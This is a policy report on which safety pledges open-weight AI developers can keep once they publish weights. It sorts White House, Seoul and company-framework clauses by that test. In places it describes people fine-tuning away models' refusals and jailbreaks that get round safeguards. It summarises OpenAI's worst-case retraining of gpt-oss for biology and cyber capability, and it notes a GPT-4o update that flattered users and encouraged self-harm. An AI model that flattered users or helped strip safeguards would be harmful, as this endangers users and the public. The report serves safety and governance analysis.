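# Safety Pledges That Developers of Open-Weight AI Models Cannot Keep

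## What an open-weight release gives away, and which pledges are at issue

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters have been published by its developer, so anyone can download it, run it on their own machines and modify it. Meta, Mistral AI, Alibaba and DeepSeek release models this way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the parameters of their strongest models on servers they control and offer access through an app or a programming interface. Since 2023, companies in both groups have made public safety pledges, many of them to governments. They have promised to test their models, look out for misuse, restrict dangerous uses and, if the risk is too high, not deploy at all. Some of these promises depend on the developer being able to see and change the model while other people are using it, which the developer cannot do after an open-weight release.

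### Weights, hosting and publication

A language model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters. Engineers train the model by running it on enormous amounts of text and repeatedly adjusting these numbers until its predictions improve. To run the finished model, a computer combines the weights with the user's text and calculates the next words. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can therefore run the model. Meta's newest large release has 816 billion parameters, and according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), two high-end Apple desktop computers are enough to run it.

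With hosted access, the model runs on the developer's servers, and users send requests over the internet and receive only the answers. The developer can change the weights by retraining the model or swapping in another version, and every user gets the change with the next request. At the interface, the software that carries requests and answers, the developer can keep logs, run filters and block what the filters flag. It can also check users' identities, limit their access or ban them. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, a 2023 paper, lists user restrictions and safety filters as the controls that OpenAI and Anthropic keep by offering their models only through an interface.

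A developer that publishes a model's weights can't use its interface or accounts to control people who run private copies, because they send it no requests and need no account. The developer can still retrain its own copy and publish the result, but nobody has to install the new version, and anyone who downloads the weights can alter them. The download includes protections trained into the model (built-in safeguards), such as a habit of refusing dangerous requests, though users can try to change them. It doesn't include protections that run on the host's servers (service-side safeguards).

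People usually do that work by fine-tuning, a short round of further training on a small set of chosen examples. A hospital might fine-tune a model to teach it clinical vocabulary, but the same method can also train away its refusals. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) reports that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

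Some people use open-weight models through hosting companies, where the developer may still have some oversight. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, distinguish users who run a model on their own hardware, those who rent general-purpose cloud computers, and those who go to a company that specialises in hosting open models. A specialised host knows which models it is running, so the developer could arrange with it to monitor or moderate some of the use. Meta's release was available from several such hosts on its first day, but it was also available as a download. A user who dislikes one host's filters can move to another host or download the model and run it themselves.

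Release is also irreversible. Kapoor and colleagues point out that a developer can ask the sites that distribute a model to stop, but cannot revoke the copies people already have, which can be passed on through peer-to-peer networks. Meta intended its first LLaMA model, in early 2023, for approved researchers only, but copies were circulating publicly within weeks. Modified copies, or derivatives, make the problem larger. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026), reports more than 170,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models, citing Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Withdrawing a Qwen model completely would mean reaching everyone who has derivatives of it, as well as everyone who downloaded the original.

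None of this requires the model to be open source in the strict sense. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) reserves that term for releases that also include the training data and code, which researchers need to rebuild or properly study a model. Most developers release only the weights. The difference hardly matters for the question of control, since the weights alone are enough to run and alter the model.

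### Three bodies of pledges

The first set of pledges dates from 21 July 2023, when President Biden hosted Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI at the White House, according to the fact sheet archived by AGORA as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Eight more companies joined on 12 September 2023, according to the White House: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple followed in July 2024. The eight commitments include adversarial testing, protecting unreleased weights, and marking AI-generated images and sound.

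These commitments have no legal force. In the White House document that sets them out, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, the companies say only that they intend to keep them until regulation on substantially the same issues takes effect. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that nobody set up penalties or a way of monitoring compliance, and that the commitments remained in place when the government rescinded Biden's executive order on AI. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and checked each company's public disclosures up to the end of 2024 against them. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. A low score could mean that a company did little or that it published little, and the companies had never promised to publish anything for most of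 the commitments.

In July 2023, the White House commitments that mention particular models covered only those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". An open-weight model that trails the best closed ones falls outside that description, however many people download it. Wang and colleagues recount that when the second group of companies signed, the White House changed the point of comparison to the most advanced model that the company itself had produced. Under that wording, a developer's new flagship is covered even if a competitor has a stronger model.

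The second set came from the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024. The UK government's press release *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) named sixteen signatories. Nine were American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Inflection AI and xAI. The others were Cohere of Canada, Mistral AI of France, Naver and Samsung Electronics of South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of Abu Dhabi, and Zhipu, the Chinese company now called Z.ai. Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI joined on 7 February 2025, as MLex (2025) reported. These commitments are voluntary too. Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed them in the press release but said other regulatory measures would have to accompany them.

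The full text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), repeats the substance of the eight White House commitments in its preamble. Signatories also agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and to withhold any model they cannot keep below them. The commitments apply to models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", which again leaves a developer some room to argue that a model a few months behind is out of scope. They make no exception for models whose weights a company intends to publish, although the issue was known at the time. In the press release, the Technology Innovation Institute's chief executive said the institute was committed to open-sourcing its language models, and Meta's president of global affairs pointed to the recent release of Llama 3.

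The third set of pledges follows from the second. Each Seoul signatory promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. A safety framework is a company's policy on how it tests for severe risks and what it does when it finds them. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes these frameworks as nested if-then commitments, in which the company applies safeguards it specified in advance if a model's measured capability crosses a risk threshold. Some companies had begun publishing frameworks earlier, in September 2023. By December 2025, twelve companies had published one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

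A company can rewrite its own framework, but the law has begun to attach duties to it. Zhang cites California's SB 53, which requires frontier developers to disclose how they govern and mitigate risk, and the documentation duties in the EU's AI Act. Zhang says these rules so far mostly enforce transparency and let developers choose their technical safeguards. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks as the legal deadlines approached, but that these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

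The table shows the main signatories that publish weights. Its frameworks column uses METR's count and the list of companies without a framework in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, both as of December 2025.

| Developer | White House | Seoul | Framework by December 2025 | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | July 2023 | May 2024 | Yes | Llama, Muse Spark Open |
| Google | July 2023 | May 2024 | Yes | Gemma |
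| OpenAI | July 2023 | May 2024 | Yes | gpt-oss |
| Amazon | July 2023 | May 2024 | Yes | Ergo |
| IBM | September 2023 | May 2024 | Summary of existing practice only | Granite |
| Nvidia | September 2023 | February 2025 | Yes | Nemotron |
| Stability AI | September 2023 | Not a signatory | Not promised | Stable Diffusion |
| Mistral AI | Not a signatory | May 2024 | No | Mistral, Mixtral |
| Technology Innovation Institute | Not a signatory | May 2024 | No | Falcon |
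| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not a signatory | May 2024 | No | GLM |
| MiniMax | Not a signatory | February 2025 | No | MiniMax-M1 |

Google, OpenAI and Amazon appear here because they publish the weights of some models and host others, so a company may be able to keep a pledge for one product but not for another. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, three of the most important open-weight developers, are on neither list of signatories.

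### What "structurally cannot" means

A developer structurally cannot perform a duty that requires a power it gave up by releasing the model's weights. One test is whether even a developer with perfect intentions and an unlimited budget would be unable to perform the duty for a copy on a stranger's computer.

Casper and colleagues describe two cases from OpenAI. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside evaluation then found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI was able to restore the previous version because it held the weights. Later that year it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which has since reached more than three million downloads a month. If the same fault had turned up in that model, OpenAI, with much the same willingness and wealth, could have published a corrected file and asked people to use it, but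 it could not have replaced the copies that others already held.

A company may also fail to keep a pledge because it is unwilling or lacks the money, which is different from being unable to keep it because its weights are public. Of the eight White House commitments, companies scored worst on protecting unreleased weights, averaging 17%, and eleven of the sixteen scored zero. Wang and colleagues suggest some innocent explanations: companies naturally keep quiet about their security practices, and a few signatories hardly develop models. But a company that plans to release its weights can still guard them until then. If a small laboratory cannot pay outside experts to test its model, a grant would solve the problem, but money cannot recover weights that others have already downloaded.

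Being unable to keep a pledge does not excuse a developer that had the power to keep it until release and chose to give that power up. It is fair to ask whether the developer should have made the pledge or released the weights. Hosting a model does not guarantee that a pledge succeeds either. Users also use prompts to get around the safeguards on hosted models, and some hosts sell fine-tuning as a service, which has its own weaknesses. A closed developer whose weights were stolen would be in much the same position as an open one, which is a good reason for the pledges to cover the security of unreleased weights.

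After an open-weight release, a developer may still be able to monitor and ban some ordinary customers, because the largest open models need expensive hardware and many people will use them through a commercial host that could cooperate with the developer. This is least likely to work for the people whom monitoring and bans are meant to stop, since they have the most reason to avoid a cooperative host. Hardware is also becoming less of an obstacle now that a model of 816 billion parameters fits on two desktop machines.

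### Open-weight models in late 2026

Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, names Z.ai's GLM 5.3, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3.8. Meta released Muse Spark Open on 15 October 2026. Lambert's *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (2026) ranks it near DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, behind GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, and well ahead of any earlier American open model.

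*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the days between a publicly available closed model first reaching a score on a general index of ability and the release of an open-weight model with the same score. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the current leader among open-weight models, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. Amazon's Ergo, now the strongest American open-weight model, was 175 days behind on 1 December.

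Misuse is a more immediate worry with cyberattack skills. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that leading open-weight models trail the best closed models in these skills by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. The seven-month figure comes from simulated attacks on whole networks, including one of 32 steps that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. In these attacks, GLM-5.2 only matched a model almost seven months older. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it had fewer of them, and thinks its set-up slightly understated what the open models can do.

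AISI also warned against projecting the trend forward. Two closed models of April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability AISI had ever seen, and it did not know whether open models would make similar jumps. In August, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested an open model, Kimi K3. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the model beat GLM-5.2 but fell well short of the leading American models at developing exploits, which are programs that use software flaws to break into systems. Its safeguards did not stop it from helping with exploit development.

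## Sorting the clauses by whether they need control after release

The White House and Seoul texts each contain eight numbered promises. A developer that publishes its weights can keep most of them, but not those that require it to see, change or stop a copy that someone else holds.

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) did a similar check for *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of Z.ai and Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety. They took an earlier framework for frontier models in general, written by Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Lab, and looked for measures that assume a developer can restrict access, monitor use or roll back a release. For models of middling risk, the earlier framework relied on checking users' identities, restricting what passes through the API, and overseeing where and how people deploy the model. Tse and colleagues concluded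 that a developer loses all of these measures when it publishes the weights.

### The test and its verdicts

A promise *can be met* if the developer can do everything it requires using only its own copy of the model, staff and documents. It can be met *in part* if the developer can do some of the work that way but would need to see or control other people's copies to finish it. It *cannot be met* if the promised action has to happen on every copy.

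The verdicts below concern only downloaded copies. Google can keep all sixteen promises for people who use its models through its own service. "Can be met" means only that the developer has the necessary power, though it may still do the job badly. The wording comes from the White House document and AGORA's copy of the Seoul text.

| Clause | What signatories promise | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
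| White House 1 | Test models internally and with outside experts | Can be met | The developer tests its own copy before publishing it |
| White House 2 | Work toward sharing information on risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards | In part | It can share its own findings but can't see attempts on private copies |
| White House 3 | Protect proprietary and unreleased weights | Can be met | The duty lasts only until the developer chooses to publish |
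| White House 4 | Reward outsiders who report weaknesses | In part | It can pay for reports but can't repair copies that others hold |
| White House 5 | Mark AI-generated audio and images, and provide a tool to recognise them | Cannot be met | Whoever runs the copy decides whether to apply the mark |
| White House 6 | Report capabilities, limitations, and appropriate and inappropriate uses | Can be met | The developer has to describe bad uses, not prevent them |
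| White House 7 | Prioritise research on societal risks | Can be met | Research needs no access to users |
| White House 8 | Help address society's greatest challenges | Can be met | Open models can serve this purpose too |
| Seoul I | Assess risks across the AI lifecycle | In part | It can keep testing its own copy but can't observe most use or every derivative |
| Seoul II | Set thresholds for intolerable risk and check for breaches | Can be met | It can choose thresholds that it can test on its own copy |
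| Seoul III | Explain how it will choose and apply mitigations | Can be met | The duty is to describe a plan |
| Seoul IV | Set out what it will do if risk exceeds a threshold, and withhold the model if necessary | In part | It can refuse to publish but can't end the use of published weights |
| Seoul V | Invest in better assessment and safeguards, and identify more as needed | In part | It can devise a new safeguard but can't install it on existing copies |
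| Seoul VI | Assign responsibility and resources for I to V | Can be met | This is internal management |
| Seoul VII | Be open about how it carries out the commitments | Can be met | It controls what it publishes and tells governments |
| Seoul VIII | Explain what part outsiders play | Can be met | It knows whom it has consulted |

Developers of open-weight models can meet ten of the sixteen Seoul clauses, can partly meet five, and cannot meet one. This is largely because signatories promise to assess, set out, articulate, invest and explain, and a company can do nearly all of that without controlling the model after release.

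The marking clause is the only one that fails outright. Companies promised to mark audio and visual content from "any of their publicly available systems" in scope. A hosted service can mark each picture before the user receives it, but someone running the weights at home can skip that step. Building the marking into the weights doesn't help either, because users can remove it by fine-tuning or editing the model, as Tse and colleagues note. The developer can still provide a detection tool, but it will miss any picture that was never marked. This problem affects only developers of image, audio and video models, because the commitment doesn't cover text.

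The Seoul preamble repeats the marking promise more loosely. Signatories agree to "develop and deploy mechanisms" that help users recognise AI-generated audio or images, but the text omits the word "robust" and the reference to any publicly available system. Marking the output of the developer's hosted product might therefore be enough. This matters for Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute, Z.ai and MiniMax, which signed only the Seoul text.

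The "in part" verdict on rewards for reporting weaknesses is less certain, because it is based more on the commitment's purpose than its wording. Companies promise only to encourage disclosure, which an open developer can fully do, and outsiders can examine downloaded weights more closely than a hosted model. But according to the fact sheet that accompanied the commitments, archived by AGORA, a reporting mechanism allows problems to be "found and fixed quickly". An open developer can find problems but can't fix them on other people's copies.

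White House 7 is mainly about research, but it also includes a general promise to empower trust and safety teams, the staff who deal with abuse of a product. These teams can advise on whether to release a model, but they have no accounts to block when strangers run it on their own machines. This promise seems too small a part of the commitment to change its classification.

Whether Seoul II requires control after release depends largely on the kind of threshold a company picks. Under the commitment, thresholds can be based on capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or deployment contexts, and it should be possible to tell whether a model has breached them. A developer can measure a capability on its own copy of the model, including a version it has deliberately retrained. A threshold based on deployment context is harder to check because the developer cannot list all the places where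 people run the model.

In Seoul IV, signatories commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they can't keep the risk below their thresholds. Before release, an open developer can keep this commitment as well as any other developer. But the paragraph also covers what a company will do if its model "poses" excessive risk, in the present tense, and a company may discover such a risk months after release. By then an open developer can only take down its own download page and cancel the next version.

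In Seoul V, signatories promise to invest in their abilities and to have processes that identify additional mitigations "as needed to ensure risks remain below the pre-defined thresholds". The text does not expressly require them to apply a new mitigation to a model already in use. An open developer can study why a safeguard failed and build a better one into its next model. Someone who reads "ensure" as the main requirement would still call the commitment impossible for an open developer, since nobody can ensure anything about a copy they can't reach. The table has "in part" because the narrower reading fits the sentence better.

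### Duties that appear in neither text

Neither text requires a company to monitor users, cap their usage or roll a model back to an earlier version. The word "monitor" does not appear in the White House document. Its only reference to identifying users is in the commitment on marking, under which the mark need not include information that identifies the user.

Under the Seoul text, companies are to monitor how close a model is to breaching a threshold and whether their mitigations are adequate. The text leaves the method open, so a company might check its mitigations by watching its users or by running laboratory tests. Seoul III gives two examples of mitigations, changing how the system behaves and securing unreleased weights, but does not list account bans or usage limits.

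Signing these texts therefore did not commit an open-weight developer to monitor or restrict its users. The Seoul signatories did agree to publish safety frameworks with mitigations of their own choosing, and most of the duties that need control after release come from those frameworks.

### Duties in the developers' own frameworks

METR compared the twelve frameworks that companies had published by December 2025. All twelve contained measures against misuse of a deployed model, eleven covered the security of weights, and nine set conditions for halting deployment. METR noted that deployment measures work only while the developer securely holds the weights. Most of the frameworks come from companies that host their strongest models, so, unsurprisingly, many of the measures assume hosting.

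Some of the documents METR quoted have since changed. METR quoted version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, but the company issued a substantially revised version 3.0 on 24 February 2026, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect on 8 July and is organised around a safety roadmap, regular risk reports with external review, and recommendations for the whole industry. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is now at version 3.1, while METR quoted version 3.0.

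OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, describes how the company meets Californian and European rules. METR's quotations from the older *Preparedness Framework* (2025) remain relevant because OpenAI (2026), in announcing the new document, called the older one the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

The next table groups the duties in the frameworks by type, using the clauses that METR collected. The Anthropic entries describe version 2.2 and the Google DeepMind entries version 3.0. The table shows what closed developers have been willing to promise, but not always the rules those companies follow today.

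| Type of duty | Examples | Verdict for a downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Test for dangerous capabilities against thresholds | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI | Can be met |
| Secure the weights | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI | Can be met until publication |
| Train the model to refuse harmful requests | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft | In part: users can remove the training |
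| Block harmful prompts or answers as the model runs | Anthropic, xAI, Amazon, Cohere | Cannot be met |
| Monitor use and keep logs | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft | Cannot be met |
| Verify users, moderate accounts or admit only trusted users | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft | Cannot be met |
| Repair newly found weaknesses in a deployed model | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon | Cannot be met |
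| Withdraw a deployed model or replace it with a weaker one | Anthropic | Cannot be met |
| Refuse to deploy, or pause deployment | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI | In part: only before publication |

An open-weight developer cannot meet five of these nine types, compared with one of the sixteen clauses in the White House and Seoul texts. If it copied a closed company's framework word for word, it would be promising several things it could not do.

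Anthropic's version 2.2 was the most detailed about what happens after deployment. For models above a certain capability threshold, the company had to show that it would quickly find and counter new methods of attack, for example by patching the system, keeping logs and contacting the police where appropriate. It also had to define in advance what evidence would show that risk was staying within the accepted range. It could give trusted users a version with fewer safeguards only if it used substitutes such as vetting and monitoring. If Anthropic found that a deployed model needed stronger safeguards and it could not provide even temporary ones, it would withdraw the model and replace it with a less capable one.

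Version 2.2 also required Anthropic to document how models running in a partner company's environment would meet the same criteria, even if the partner used different safeguards. This is about as far as the responsibility of a developer of hosted models can extend, because a partner has a contract and can agree to keep logs, whereas an anonymous person with a downloaded file has made no such agreement.

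Google DeepMind's list of measures against misuse included monitoring, account moderation, user verification, and detecting and patching jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals). Microsoft promised to monitor for abuse under its product terms and, where appropriate, to begin with a phased release to trusted users. Monitoring and account moderation end once a developer publishes the weights, but a phased release is still useful to an open developer because it can reconsider at each phase before the weights go out.

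The OpenAI clauses in METR's comparison are less specific about tools. For each deployment, the company identifies ways severe harm could occur, selects safeguards against it, and decides how effective each safeguard must be. An open developer could follow the same procedure, but it would have to leave out every safeguard that runs on a server, and the rest might not be enough to justify a release.

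As one of its safeguards, xAI uses the system prompt, text that the host places before every conversation, to instruct its models not to deceive users. People who run downloaded weights write the system prompt themselves, so xAI's instruction applies only if they choose to include it.

Tse and colleagues include rate limits among the controls that a host has in principle, though METR does not list usage caps as a separate type in its comparison.

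### Wording that makes formal compliance easier

The phrasing of the White House and Seoul texts also helps open-weight developers. Most importantly, the duty to protect weights covers only those that are "proprietary and unreleased". The stated aim is to reduce the risk of "unsanctioned release", so a company that publishes its weights on purpose doesn't break the commitment. Under the fact sheet, as archived by AGORA, companies should also release weights "only when intended and when security risks are considered". A company that releases its weights deliberately therefore only has to consider the security risks, with no rule about what it must conclude.

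Excluding weights that a company intends to publish is reasonable, since it would make little sense to ask the company to keep them secret. But the exclusion means that the commitment does not protect against the risks of an intended release. Later rules have kept the distinction. Seoul III refers to "unreleased model weights", as does the provision of California's SB 53 that METR quotes. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI likewise requires protection against unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft.

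The scope clause gives a company more room for argument. The July 2023 wording lists GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and DALL-E 2 as examples of the "current industry frontier", so "current" could mean July 2023 or the day a company releases its model. If it means July 2023, nearly every large model of 2026 is in scope, open or closed. If it means the release day, the developer of an open-weight model that trails the frontier has no obligations under the commitments on testing, marking and public reports, because each refers to models or systems "within scope". The more general promises on information sharing and research would still apply. The revised wording of September 2023 leaves less room for this argument.

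"As appropriate" appears twice in the White House text and four times in the Seoul text, but only in clauses that an open developer could carry out in full. In the White House text, it qualifies how companies work with governments, academics and standards bodies. In the Seoul text, it lets developers decide whether to assess risk before and during training, which evaluations to consider, when to consult governments about thresholds, and what to share with them in confidence. It never qualifies the duty to mark content, where an open developer most needs the leeway.

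Other phrases give more leeway to a developer that can't see its users. Companies only "work toward" information sharing, so one that shares its test results and admits it knows nothing about private copies has probably kept its word. In Seoul V, signatories "will" continually invest, and this "should" include processes to monitor and identify mitigations, so the verb is weaker for the part that an open developer finds hardest.

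Finally, the Seoul signatories' approaches to all eight paragraphs "may evolve in the future", given the state of the science. A company that changes its approach must publicly explain the change and its reasons. With such an explanation, it could drop user monitoring from its framework because it now publishes weights. But it would still have to "effectively identify, assess and manage risks", the outcome that the first five paragraphs serve. Whether a developer is still managing risk effectively after giving up most of its controls is a matter of judgement, and the text does not specify who makes it. Closed developers also revise their approaches. METR's *Published company policies* lists five versions of Anthropic's policy since February 2026.

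### How the signatories scored, and what the scores leave out

The study by Wang and colleagues is the most thorough check of the White House commitments so far, and its method affects open-weight developers. The team wrote two to seven indicators for each commitment, taking the wording directly from the text. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363 (75.6%), and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. The team accepted only the companies' own documents as evidence, not press reports, leaks or outside analyses.

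For indicators about a particular model, the researchers looked at each company's flagship at the end of 2024. Several of these flagships have public weights: Meta's Llama 3.3, Microsoft's Phi-4, IBM's Granite 3.0, Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B and Stability AI's Stable Diffusion 3.5. The table compares these five companies' scores with the average for all sixteen.

| Commitment | Verdict for downloaded copies | All 16 | Meta | Microsoft | IBM | Nvidia | Stability AI |
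|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Testing | Can be met | 35% | 67% | 33% | 0% | 67% | 33% |
| 2. Information sharing | In part | 53% | 75% | 75% | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| 3. Weight security | Can be met | 23% | 0% | 67% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4. Outside reporting | In part | 34% | 50% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 5. Marking content | Cannot be met | 92% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| 6. Public reports | Can be met | 64% | 71% | 71% | 86% | 86% | 57% |
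| 7. Societal research | Can be met | 55% | 75% | 75% | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 8. Society's challenges | Can be met | 35% | 67% | 67% | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| All 30 indicators | | 53% | 67% | 73% | 53% | 50% | 37% |

The five companies average 56%, slightly above the general average, so the study provides no evidence that publishing weights is associated with poor compliance. But it was not designed to test this, since none of its 30 indicators covers whether a company's weights are public or whether a safeguard still works on a downloaded copy.

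Marking is the one White House commitment that an open-weight developer cannot keep for downloaded copies, yet companies scored higher on it than on any other. This is partly because the researchers gave full points by default to companies whose flagship model produced no images or audio, which is why IBM and Nvidia scored so well. The eight companies that did develop such models still averaged 83.9%. Stability AI received its points for marking images and providing a way to recognise them because it had built a labelling standard called Content Credentials into its programming interface, which people running downloaded copies of Stable Diffusion 3.5 were not using.

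Meta received its points for AudioSeal (a watermark for AI-generated speech), for visible labels on photorealistic images, and for building tools to identify such markers. The scores don't show how much of the content made with a company's models carries a mark, because the researchers looked for evidence that each company had a marking system and did not test its output.

The paper reports two average scores for weight security, 17% in its abstract and 23% in its detailed results. They differ only because the first counts Palantir as scoring zero and the second gives it full marks. Four of the five companies with open-weight flagship models scored zero, but so did Apple, Adobe and Inflection. Meta had said it intended to detect insider threats and restrict access to weights, but the researchers found no evidence that it had done so.

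Meta also said it had met the information-sharing commitment by publishing material about its models' capabilities and limitations. Wang and colleagues counted that material as public reporting, and gave credit for information sharing only when a company passed information privately to other companies or governments. Meta still scored 75%, mostly through its membership of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members exchange information about risks. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing with government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models before and after release.

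Some of this unevenness comes from asking sixteen very different companies to make the same eight promises. Wang and colleagues recommend that governments write commitments for particular companies or positions in the supply chain. The White House did so in September 2024, when it obtained pledges against AI-generated sexual images and gave Meta and Microsoft different duties according to the platforms they run. A government could likewise set separate duties for hosted models and published weights.

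## Testing and deciding before release

An open-weight developer can fully keep the pledges on testing, thresholds and public reports because it can do all the work before it releases the model. Its engineers can prompt the model, retrain it, study its internal workings and give outside experts access. But this work is harder than it is for a hosted model.

A company that publishes its model's weights has to test what other people could turn the model into, while a company that hosts its model can test the product its customers will use, with filters, account checks and refusals in place. Tse and colleagues recommend judging a release by the most dangerous version that a well-resourced group could produce by fine-tuning the model, editing or compressing its weights, or merging it with another model. Most users couldn't make these changes themselves, but a skilled team can publish its altered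 version for anyone to download.

The developer also has less room for error in its thresholds, since it can't count on filters or bans to reduce the risk. Tse and colleagues would treat an open model as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a hosted one. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests setting the threshold well below the level of human experts, for example halfway to that level.

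Developers have often tested only the version they were about to release. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, point out that developers of recent open models had estimated harm by how often the model refused unsafe prompts, which doesn't show what the model can do after someone trains the refusals away. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, found no report that Meta had tried modifying Llama 2 or Llama 3 during its safety testing, although it published the weights of both.

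### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues at the company retrained a near-final version to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, then measured what it could do.

They first defined the attacker as a group with technical expertise, good training infrastructure, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also tracks a third danger, AI that improves itself, but the team left it out because the model was far from the threshold and a short round of retraining was unlikely to change that.

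Next they trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training strengthens those that earn a reward, and they rewarded compliance. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities.

For biology, they then trained the model to use a web browser and to answer specialist questions from public and in-house collections. They also created extra training material on finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, the skill where the model was furthest behind human experts. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to find a hidden piece of text. They kept the professional-level challenges and five simulated computer networks for the final test.

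The main comparison was with o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had already judged to be below its "High" threshold in both fields. In biology, a model reaches High if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The team used a version of o3 without refusals for the biology tests, to approximate what a determined person might get out of the hosted model. In biology, they also compared gpt-oss with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

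| Tests | Retrained gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's four biology tests | One point ahead on one, behind on three | Generally the strongest, in some cases by very little |
| Four biology tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit | About equal on average | About 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser |
| Professional capture-the-flag challenges | Behind | Not compared |
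| Simulated networks | Neither solved any without hints | Not compared |

The biology results show why testing only the version to be released is not enough. On a set of long-answer questions about biological threats, the model that OpenAI planned to release scored zero because it refused to answer. After retraining, it scored above the rough human expert baseline of 20%. The retrained model still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

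Retraining made little difference in cybersecurity because the original model had never refused the tasks, and a browser rarely helped. The model mostly failed for general reasons, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up on a promising approach too early. The team tried several other ways to improve its performance, but none added more than four percentage points. Repeating attempts could help, but the team estimated that the model would need 367 tries to reach a 75% success rate on the professional challenges. An attacker could make that many attempts while searching public code for flaws, but would have trouble staying unnoticed on a live system.

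OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out two questions about the release that these results helped answer. The first was whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to High capability in biology or cybersecurity. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the retrained model had not reached that level. The second was whether the release would significantly advance open models' biological capabilities. OpenAI decided that it would not, because on most tests at least one existing open model came close to the retrained model. Wallace and colleagues say the results contributed to the decision to release, and accept that gpt-oss may have added a small amount of biological capability.

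The comparison with other open models was deliberately tough on gpt-oss. The team retrained only their own model, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could do with the others. This makes the finding of a small difference more convincing, but it also means the study doesn't establish the worst case for open models as a group.

### What outsiders could check

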